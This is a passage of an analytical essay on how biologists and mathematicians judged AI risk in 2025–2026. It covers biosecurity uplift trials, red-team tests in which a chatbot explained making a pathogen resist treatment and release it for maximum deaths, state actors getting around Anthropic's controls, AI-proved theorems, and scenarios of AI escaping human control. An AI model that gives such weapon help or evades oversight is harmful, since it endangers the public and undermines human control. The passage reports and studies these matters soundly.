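The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, followed by the biosecurity experts'. The virologists' largest mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected almost a third to succeed, and thought AI would add only another ten percentage points. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn, but there were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could be partly chance.

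The survey's median estimate for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study. Experts in that study had predicted that their estimate would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if a model matched the virologists, and o3 had done so before this survey began. The figures show little sign of that increase, although the panel was a different mix of people and the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard about o3, and others may have thought that companies' new safeguards offset the added risk.

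Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, so the whole change may not be due to the trial's results. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it, the median forecast rose to 0.7%.

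These experts treated capability as evidence about risk, but most of them changed their views only a little or not at all after a large surprise about what AI could do. That makes sense if they thought other obstacles mattered more. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks how much of the barrier to making a dangerous pathogen is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time. She writes that AI mainly helps with knowledge and that physical work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

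Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, thinks the skill barrier is high. He told the New York Times that viruses are like the finest clocks, and asked whether a do-it-yourselfer could take apart and reassemble a Swiss watch. But he worried about what AI could do for experienced people. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, so a trial in which beginners fail reassures them only mildly.

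Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, since both the models and people's skill with them were improving. On the other hand, they note that they had supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

Failed lab work can also persuade biologists that AI is harmless, however well the model performs. In *Guess I was wrong about AIxBio risks*, a laboratory worker recalls that a supposedly competent team never managed to assemble the pieces of DNA it needed. The worker concluded that nobody untrained could build a weapon from ChatGPT's instructions and that the threat was negligible, but later abandoned that view, as the title indicates. Research on older technologies didn't suggest this kind of dismissal, which came from seeing how difficult biology was rather than from catching a model making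 mistakes.

### Seven experts read the same conversations

In summer 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening it explained how to make a dangerous pathogen resist treatment, and then how to release the pathogen to cause the most deaths. Relman told the New York Times that it was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask, "with this level of deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". He went for a walk to clear his head. The company added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient.

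Relman's case nearly fits the pattern of scientists becoming alarmed when a model is more capable than they expected, since one answer on one evening shook him. But a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the model, so other scientists can't repeat the test. The company also hired him because he was already an expert on biological threats. The danger was that a person would follow the plan, although the word "deviousness" suggests a machine with bad intentions. His story is therefore evidence about misuse risk, and very little evidence about loss of control.

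Esvelt warned about synthetic biology for years before chatbots could discuss it, so his alarm can't have started with them. He still tests new models, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He wants companies to remove more biological information from their public products and share it only with approved users.

The New York Times showed seven experts in virology and biosecurity more than a dozen worrying conversations from Esvelt and others. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists, because experienced attackers often find it harder to weaponize a virus than to make it.

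The companies disagreed. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said there was an enormous difference between plausible text and what someone would need to act. Google said its own biologists had judged some of the answers to be public and harmless. The companies have an interest in saying so, and Esvelt, who has spent years warning of this danger, isn't neutral either. Even experts with no stake would struggle to settle the dispute by reading the answers, because they can judge whether a plan is realistic but not how often someone who tried it would succeed.

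In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence about people who had sought such help. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the company found and stopped five cases in which its model Claude was helping with work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said the cases showed that state actors of concern were doing significant research with possible military uses and regularly getting around its controls. It said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help.

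Biosecurity experts reacted differently to the cases. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens involved were existing threats to public health, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Some of the researchers had hidden their location to get access to Claude. Koblentz said this might indicate a secret weapons programme, or just scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more troubled that no US policy required anyone to look for such cases, as Anthropic had done voluntarily.

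### Biologists who design with AI

Biologists who use AI to design proteins and viruses also disagree about its risks, even though they know both the tools and the obstacles. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, sees "tremendous upside". His team used Evo, an AI model that works with DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, to design viruses that kill bacteria, including some that resist antibiotics. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, he said the team had wanted the model to generate the entire genome in one pass, and that "we didn't add anything". But he has also said the latest version of Evo could invent lethal toxins as well as proteins that fight cancer.

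Claus Wilke, who develops AI systems for protein design and has designed viruses on a computer, is the most dismissive of catastrophic risk among the biologists in this section. Belshaw quotes at length from Wilke's essay in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that someone might one day use an AI-designed agent to kill hundreds or a few thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not worth worrying about for at least another few decades.

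His reason is that viruses usually face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread, and nobody has done the basic science needed to overcome it. He argues that an AI system couldn't work out how to do that without long and expensive experiments. He adds that COVID-19 was close to the most damaging combination possible, and that it did not end civilisation.

This argument is good against a virus that wipes out humanity, but weaker against a smaller catastrophe. COVID-19, which violated no biological law, killed millions of people, far more than the 100,000 deaths in the forecasting study. To dismiss a disaster on that scale, Wilke needs his other claim, that designing such a virus with AI is virtually impossible.

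Jason Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, thinks colleagues like Wilke encourage complacency. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), he agrees that AI can't invent an entirely new virus and that an attacker would still need supplies and equipment. But he says AI tools already beat experts at some of the tasks involved in changing the properties of existing viruses. In a podcast episode about the article, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), he argues that the danger is real but doesn't threaten civilisation.

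His main evidence is the success rate of designed proteins. In 2022, at best about one in 1,000 would bind to its intended target, so a team needed to make and test about 1,000 designs for each success. By 2025, he writes, AI had raised the best rate to about half, so a team needed only about two. The best designs had improved less than the success rate, but a small team could now make progress on a small budget. Wilke's argument concerns what the best-equipped scientists can't do, while Kaelber is watching how many people can now do what only those scientists could do before.

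Their disagreement suggests that hands-on experience may not settle how dangerous AI is. Both know the tools well, and they agree about most of the obstacles. They also agree that AI is unlikely to produce a virus that ends civilisation, so their answers to a poll only about extinction might match.

Kaelber doubts that slowing down frontier models would do much to prevent biological attacks, because specialised tools matter more than chatbots for designing biological molecules. If so, Relman and Esvelt were testing the less important kind of tool. But Richard Moulange, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects the distinction to fade. He told Transformer that biologists would soon send their questions to AI agents that choose and run the specialised tools, then explain the results in ordinary language.

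## 2026: famous problems fall and mathematicians fear for their discipline

Mathematicians can usually check a proof, whereas biologists who test AI models for misuse often can't tell whether a convincing answer would work in practice. By the start of 2026, mathematicians' shock at AI had turned into something more like wonder, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Between May and November, models settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and many mathematicians began to fear for their discipline.

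### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The first problem to fall was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called Erdős's question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

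In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable had found. The conjecture is about functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. Fable found a function that meets this condition but gives the same output for two different inputs, so no function can undo it. To check this, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and the two outputs. Terence Tao wrote that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

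OpenAI announced in August that an internal version of its next major model, Astra, had solved ten more open problems. One answer showed that some groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) are not "sofic", which roughly means that finite rearrangements can't approximate them. Most experts had believed for about 15 years that such a group existed, but nobody had proved it. OpenAI said the results cost roughly $2,000.

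The September result was far more expensive. It concerned whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a *singularity*, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents worked for 88 hours, sent each other almost 5 million messages, and cost several million dollars to run. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

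The agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that developed a singularity. An outside force pushes the fluid in this construction, and the force was smooth in each separate flow but not in the combination. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and the agents found a way to provide one.

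On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Riemann thought it very probable that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where this function equals zero all lie exactly on a certain line. Mathematicians knew that these points all lie less than 1/2 from the line. AI had already proved that the distance is at most 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge and Claude's proof showed that it is zero.

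Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had found every step valid. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the Riemann hypothesis, but this is a much smaller job than reading the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

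These results are strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, and they soon made one important reservation out of date. On August 12, Timothy Gowers had pointed out that the most famous AI results so far were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A model can find a counterexample by guessing until one object works, but a proof has to cover every case. The Navier-Stokes result partly fits his description, since it needed only one badly behaved flow, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not, because the hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

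The results are weaker evidence about other sciences. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so companies can train models on an almost unlimited supply of problems with reliable feedback. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent, since an experiment can take months. The results therefore justify a smaller increase in C, the chance that AI will surpass experts across all research, than they might seem to.

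### The dispute over credit and data

OpenAI began work on the Navier-Stokes problem on September 1, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had worked on closely related equations for about a year with the help of several AI models. They posted their results just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and explained that they had released it early because OpenAI had heard about their work.

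Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI staff told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had not accessed the pair's data. The company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different.

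Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck denied trying to strip him of credit and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Andreas Thom, whose work with Gábor Kun was the basis for the August result on groups, made a similar complaint. Notebookcheck reports that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. When he asked whether their conversations had entered the training data or been available to the system, an OpenAI researcher replied that this "did not happen". Thom now thinks the answer was unjustifiably broad, because in his view it addressed only direct access.

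Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, but mathematicians who even suspect that a company could learn from their drafts have a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, writes that she has a strategy for proving a result, and that another mathematician would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write up the proof. She would happily describe the strategy to a colleague, but she thinks a frontier model given the strategy could do the same work for about $200.

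### Why a solved problem can be a loss

Some mathematicians had started to organise before any famous problem fell. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the growing number of proofs written partly or wholly by AI. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which it published on June 2. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

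The group described five threats:

1. AI produces plausible arguments that reviewers struggle to tell from correct proofs.
2. Models use published work without giving proper credit.
3. Hiring and funding may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake.
4. Companies announce results in press releases before other mathematicians can evaluate them.
5. Companies may steer research towards questions that suit their models.

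The first threat should shrink as models improve and computers check more proofs. The others may grow, because more capable models give companies more influence and more results to announce. The declaration advises policymakers not to "believe the hype" about AI's abilities. This advice looks less useful after the Riemann proof, but most of the group's fears don't depend on AI being overrated. The group also worried about warfare, mass surveillance and damage to democracy, but did not mention AI escaping human control.

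*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, told Sloman that AI could be extremely useful but that this benefit was getting small compared to "the huge mess around it".

The 25 Fields medallists who protested on September 11 were more concerned about correct proofs. They saw solved problems as only a proxy for understanding, and Tao explained why in a passage that Baker quotes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. He wrote that pure mathematicians usually are not desperate for the answer to a problem. They pose it because past attempts to solve such problems have led people to new ideas, which others then developed. If AI supplies the answer early and nobody can see how it got there,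 this process may never happen, and Tao thought the solution could then be "a net negative" for mathematics.

People have caused this kind of damage without AI. Early in his career, William Thurston proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. In a 1994 essay that Understanding AI recounts, he wrote that he had been much better at proving the theorems than at communicating the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area, and research in it collapsed. This is one man's account of one subfield, but it is an example of how correct theorems can drive people away from a subject.

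Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has a good reply. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. He argues that mathematicians would be delighted and would immediately start asking questions, because knowing that an answer exists is very different from understanding it. His argument depends on having guides who can explain the proofs. Fable's counterexample was short enough for Tao to publish an explanation within weeks, but Alpöge has not yet managed to turn the Riemann proof into something people can read. Tao had warned in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to having a major result that no human could understand, and one arrived less than four months later.

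### Fewer places to learn

Many mathematicians fear most for students. Chu says that supervisors often give a new PhD student a manageable problem, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. The student learns the techniques of the field by solving it, but frontier models are now especially good at this kind of problem. If AI can write such papers easily, journals may expect more than a beginner can produce. Josephine Yu, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, told Baker that AI was "burning the ladders for the next generation".

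Chu also cites Gowers's suggestion that journals might instead expect students to use AI to prove things that AI can't prove alone, which could be easier than what students do now. Students might then still be able to publish, but they wouldn't necessarily learn as much.

Mathematicians also worry about funding. Two members of the Leiden group, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If politicians think AI can replace mathematicians, they may cut funding whether or not it can.

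Fear for the discipline seems to have been much more common than fear for humanity. Thousands signed the Leiden Declaration, while 42 signed the Royal Society letter about humanity, which was open only to the society's own mathematicians. After interviewing more than a dozen leading mathematicians, Coda Story reported that the crisis in their field was "all anyone is talking about". The signatories and interviewees are not a random sample of mathematicians, but nearly all the arguments mathematicians published between June and mid-September were about credit, training, understanding or the conduct of AI companies.

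### When Tao changed his mind

Tao was still enthusiastic about the models in March 2026, and he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI that year. He was much less cheerful by July 24, when he said in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*. He argued that mathematicians had rarely needed to choose among their goals, such as solving problems, understanding the world and building a community, because work on a hard problem served them all. Now, he said, AI could advance one goal at the expense of the others.

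He still admired the mathematics, and on September 7 he called Alpöge and Buckmaster's work "exciting" in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. Two days later, after OpenAI's announcement and Buckmaster's complaint, he looked back with mixed feelings on what he called "that infamous advertisement". According to Howlett, he thought the situation had become much worse and that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society. On September 11, he announced the medallists' declaration.

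He thought no less of what AI could do, but he had become more worried about how companies were using it. The lecture shows that much of this change came before the September dispute. His concerns had also changed a great deal since 2023, when he listed AI risks and ranked a panic that shut down beneficial uses above AI systems malfunctioning on their own.

### Mathematicians who expect to adapt

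Gowers did not sign the medallists' declaration, but he shared their sense of crisis. Over the summer he had described a future in which the literature expands enormously but no community of experts understands it. Michael Harris notes in *Mathematics is not rational really*, on his blog Silicon Reckoner, that since 1999 Gowers has described a future of mathematics without mathematicians, which he thinks is very likely but isn't particularly happy about. The models of 2026 could therefore surprise him by arriving early, but they were less likely to change his view of where mathematics was going.

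Matt Baker, also at Georgia Tech, had been sure for at least a year that AI would transform research. He uses it to prove and formalise theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and understand ideas that interest him. He writes that he would be thrilled if he could freeze the present moment. But he found the Navier-Stokes result "an indescribable loss", partly because much of the news coverage ignored Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and partly because OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on a model that no outsider could use.

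Baker argues that committees have judged mathematicians by their publications because proving a hard theorem showed that a person could think like a mathematician. Now that a machine can prove such theorems, committees will need other ways to decide whom to hire. He expects exposition and teaching to count for more, and remains "cautiously optimistic". He thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the best mathematicians, so he does not expect human creativity to protect the profession.

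David Bessis makes a similar distinction in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He says the theorem in one of his papers was straightforward to prove once he had thought of it. He told Understanding AI that the old way of doing mathematics would not survive, but that something would replace it because people would still want to understand.

At the Philadelphia congress, Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians and found many optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in the technical details. He said mathematicians would redefine what counted as a detail as AI improved. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for Codex, which he uses to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He always starts with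 his own plan and wants the model to help him develop it faster.

Mathematicians adapted to calculators and computer algebra this way, but it only works while they can still do something better than machines. Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety that month, doubted that mathematicians would stay better at inventing new theories. He told Understanding AI that people had first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research.

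### Peter Woit and mathematicians who don't use AI

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in late July that he had not seen AI do anything new and important that he would care about, though he thought this might be only a matter of time. He also admitted that he had spent no time using the best models, so everything he knew about their abilities was second-hand. He said he did not want to pay the companies, was lazy, and thought that if he waited he would find out which tools were useful.

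Woit hadn't tried the models, but he gave another reason for being unimpressed. He has never enjoyed competitions or intricate puzzles, and he prefers deep theories that connect mathematics with fundamental physics. A clever arrangement of points on a plane would probably not have excited him even if he had watched a model find it. He was also writing before the Navier-Stokes and Riemann results, which may have impressed him more.

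Other mathematicians who avoid AI did not share his doubts about its results. Córdoba likes to joke, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." Luis Martínez-Zoroa had tried AI and found that it didn't suit the way he worked. When AI completed the programme he and Córdoba had begun, he said it would have been nice to finish it themselves and he would clearly have to adapt. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, thinks about mathematics without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text, according to The Next Web. He supported the Leiden Declaration because he thinks the goal of research is human understanding.

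Heavy use does not predict optimism either, since Neckrasov is hopeful and Baker is grieving. In this small group, people's views of what mathematics is for explain their attitudes toward AI better than how often they use it. Tsimerman loves solving hard problems, so he sees AI taking over the part of mathematics he enjoys most. Woit cares little for such problems and saw less reason to be impressed by AI's results, but he also worries about what it will do to the discipline. In June, Woit (2026), in *End of Civilization News*, called the Leiden Declaration an excellent attempt to identify the new threats to the culture of mathematics.

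### Announcements and private sessions

Chu uses language models and finds them "extremely fun" and helpful for learning mathematics. One morning in August, a friend texted her that OpenAI's model had proved the existence of a nonsofic group, and this news, rather than any of her own sessions, led her to write her essay. She was shocked, then angry, and over the day she learned that top mathematicians she knew were just as upset. She went on to urge mathematicians not to work for AI companies or check proofs for them, and to stop asking models to prove new results until the field had agreed on rules.

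Baker's account follows the same pattern. A year of using AI convinced him that it was extremely capable and made him mostly enthusiastic. His anger came from a public announcement and from what he read about the companies' conduct. He mentions an AI safety researcher who had just quit Anthropic and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Baker was angry that the companies were racing ahead with technology they themselves considered so risky, but he had read about this too, and he spent far more of his essay on the future of mathematics.

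Buckmaster is a partial exception, because he was using the models himself when they produced a result that astonished his field. He wrote that the results mattered less than the fact that a mathematician and a language model could now do such work in a month. But much of his statement was about how OpenAI had treated him, which he could not have learned from using Codex.

It makes sense that announcements caused more of this fear than private sessions did. A mathematician who gets a useful lemma from a model sees only the benefit. The harm to the discipline depends on how other people use or respond to similar models, including which problems companies choose, whom committees hire and whether students stay. Even people who knew the technology well learned of the biggest results from the news. The night before the Riemann announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether such a proof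 was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning, he learned that Alpöge had announced a proof.

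## July to December 2026: mathematicians warn of danger to humanity

Few mathematicians warned publicly in 2026 that AI might kill everyone, but they included some of the most admired alive. Three cases help show how much their own contact with the models influenced their warnings: Jacob Tsimerman's move into AI safety, the Royal Society letter, and Timothy Gowers's decision to reconsider the risk of extinction.

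### Jacob Tsimerman changes careers

Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal on July 23. When someone asked about AI at the winners' press conference in Philadelphia, he said he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI, Scientific American reports. The next day he told Understanding AI that he was using his new publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. In early September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute is not affiliated with any company, and its first full research semester starts in January 2027.

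Tsimerman was worried about AI long before the models that made news that summer. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that his concern had been growing for a decade. In July 2025, he and Critch published *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which describes ways in which all or almost all humans might die. In some scenarios people use or misuse AI, and in others AI escapes control and acts on its own. Critch and Tsimerman presented these as possibilities to avoid, and hoped that publishing them would build the public support that large institutions sometimes need before they act.

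The paper came out ten months before an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the famous results of 2026 can't have caused his fear. According to Scientific American, people who knew him well were less surprised by his announcement than everyone else was.

The 2026 models did change Tsimerman's view of how soon AI would overtake people. He was one of nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance result in May. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a shorter, human-checked version of the model's counterexample, followed by their reflections. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026) reports that Tsimerman had once tried the same idea as the model but gave up because it was taking too long. Huxiu says the result directly triggered his move to OpenAI's safety department.

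OpenAI ran that model, so Tsimerman did not have hands-on exposure in the strict sense. His experience resembles Donald Knuth's with Claude, since each man judged an answer to a problem he had already struggled with. Tsimerman was unusually well placed to judge how hard the step was, because he knew why a very good mathematician would abandon it.

In July he said he thought AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He had stopped taking graduate students because the careers they were training for might not exist. These views are about AI's capability and its harm to the discipline. In another interview, he said there is a good chance AI will lead to human extinction, but made clear that this belief was separate from his forecast about mathematics.

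Gowers also says Tsimerman changed careers because he did not see much future for the kind of research he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI might kill everyone. The first reason could have led him to leave even if he was no more worried about AI than in 2025. A mathematician who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% may keep proving theorems if he thinks they matter and few other people could prove them. Once he believes that a machine will soon do this work better, he gives up much less by leaving.

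The medal also helps explain the timing of Tsimerman's announcement, so the date alone could easily lead readers to give the models too much credit. Tsimerman told Quanta that he had let himself become obsessed with winning the medal two years earlier, and he dropped his fun side projects to focus on work that would impress the committee. By the end of January 2026 he knew he had won. As a teenager, he had similarly retired from competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because competing again could only spoil his record.

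Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that Tsimerman's decision to join an AI company drew harsh criticism. The science journalist behind Ultracold's *World’s Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*, who interviewed him for almost an hour, noted that warnings about AI benefit the companies that sell it by making their product sound powerful. But the journalist found him candid, and was a little rattled to hear such concern from a leading mathematician rather than a company spokesman. Tsimerman said he felt compelled to switch to AI research because the risks were so great, though he had not yet found the same joy in it as in mathematics. He had published his fears a year before he announced the job, so the job can't explain them.

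When the journalist objected to "doomy" language about AI, Tsimerman asked whether someone warning about nuclear weapons would get the same criticism. The comparison is a fair defence of his tone but weaker support for his claim, because people have seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city but have not yet seen an AI system that surpasses experts at everything.

His research plans suggest that he expects people to learn little about a model's aims by using it. He told Be Giant that researchers don't yet have the right ideas to make a safe superintelligence. He wants to learn how to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. There would be little reason to found an institute for this work if months of conversation could reveal a model's aims.

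### What the Royal Society letter shows

On September 16, 42 fellows wrote to Paul Nurse and asked the Royal Society to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency". Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Luckhurst reports that another 500 mathematicians eventually endorsed the letter.

The signatories' main evidence is the speed of progress. They write that within three months, OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models went from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open questions at the forefront of research.

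They were right about how capable the models were by September, but they underestimated how capable the models had been three months earlier. By mid-June, an OpenAI model had already disproved the unit distance conjecture. Progress over the summer was very fast, but part of the change was that mathematicians outside the companies could see more of it.

Green's answer to suspicions that companies are hyping their models works well for claims about capability. A company can exaggerate how useful its product is, but anyone with a computer algebra program can check whether a counterexample is real. Mathematicians with no stake in the industry can therefore confirm for themselves that the models have become extraordinarily good at mathematics.

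In the probability chain, this is evidence about C, that AI will surpass experts across research, and about how soon. A correct proof is not evidence about M, whether such an AI would pursue goals people do not want, or F, whether people would fail to stop it. The mathematicians who signed can judge C independently, but on M and F they have to rely on the same AI researchers as everyone else, many of whom work for the companies.

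A sceptical mathematician could therefore accept every theorem and still call the talk of extinction hype. Philip Ball, a science writer and not a mathematician, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

Green writes that people should be very worried about the speed of development, but he does not estimate the probability of extinction. The signatories express concern about "humanity and civilisation", which could cover mass unemployment or new weapons as well as loss of control over AI, although Green's title refers to existential risk.

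The letter is also weak evidence about the effect of using the models, because its signatories cite results that the whole field knew about. Someone who had never used a chatbot could sincerely have signed it. The rule against industry ties made the letter more credible, but it excluded Terence Tao, who supported the letter, and some of the people who knew the newest models best, since companies tend to give early access to mathematicians they work with. Tao's support suggests that the heaviest users didn't all disagree with the signatories, but he is only one person.

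### How speed could make control harder

Green's argument is better than this suggests, because speed can affect the later steps of the chain too. If nobody yet knows how to give a very capable AI system the right goals, faster progress leaves less time to find out before one is built.

The hypothetical mathematician from the start of this account had put P(C) at 0.5 after a model proved her lemma. She put P(M given C) at 0.2 and P(F given C and M) at 0.25, for a total of 2.5%. Suppose that she arrived at 0.2 in the following way. She assumes that AI this capable will have unwanted goals unless researchers first learn how to prevent it, and that they have a 10% chance of learning this in any given year. The chance that they fail for T years in a row is

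P(M given C) = 0.9^T

She originally thought they had 15 years, which gives about 0.21, close to her estimate. After watching the events of summer 2026, she decides they may have only three. The table shows the result if her other two numbers stay the same.

| Years before AI surpasses experts | P(M given C) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.21 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 0.43 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 11.3% |

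Her estimate of the risk more than triples, although she has learned nothing new about any model's goals. When she held P(M given C) at 0.2, her estimate could not exceed 5%, even if she were certain of C. Now it would be about 18% if she were certain of C and expected it within three years. A mathematician who sees only how fast AI is improving can therefore have good reason to become much more afraid.

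But faster progress raises her estimate much only if she was already worried about the AI's goals. Suppose another mathematician thinks that such an AI would have unwanted goals only one time in 50, even if nobody did any safety research. Then P(M given C) can't rise above 0.02 however little time there is, and the total can't rise above 0.25% while P(C) is 0.5. The same summer's progress in mathematics would startle him but barely change his estimate of the risk of extinction. Two signatories and a sceptic might agree about the pace of progress and disagree only about this starting assumption.

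AI could also speed up the safety research. If models made that research three times as fast, three years of it would count as nine, P(M given C) would be about 0.39, and the first mathematician's total would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%. This calculation only illustrates how speed can matter, because nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance of success or for how much AI would help.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on AI goals, seems to have changed his mind partly for this kind of reason. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe. In September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios reports that he shares fears about AI entering a rapid cycle of improving itself.

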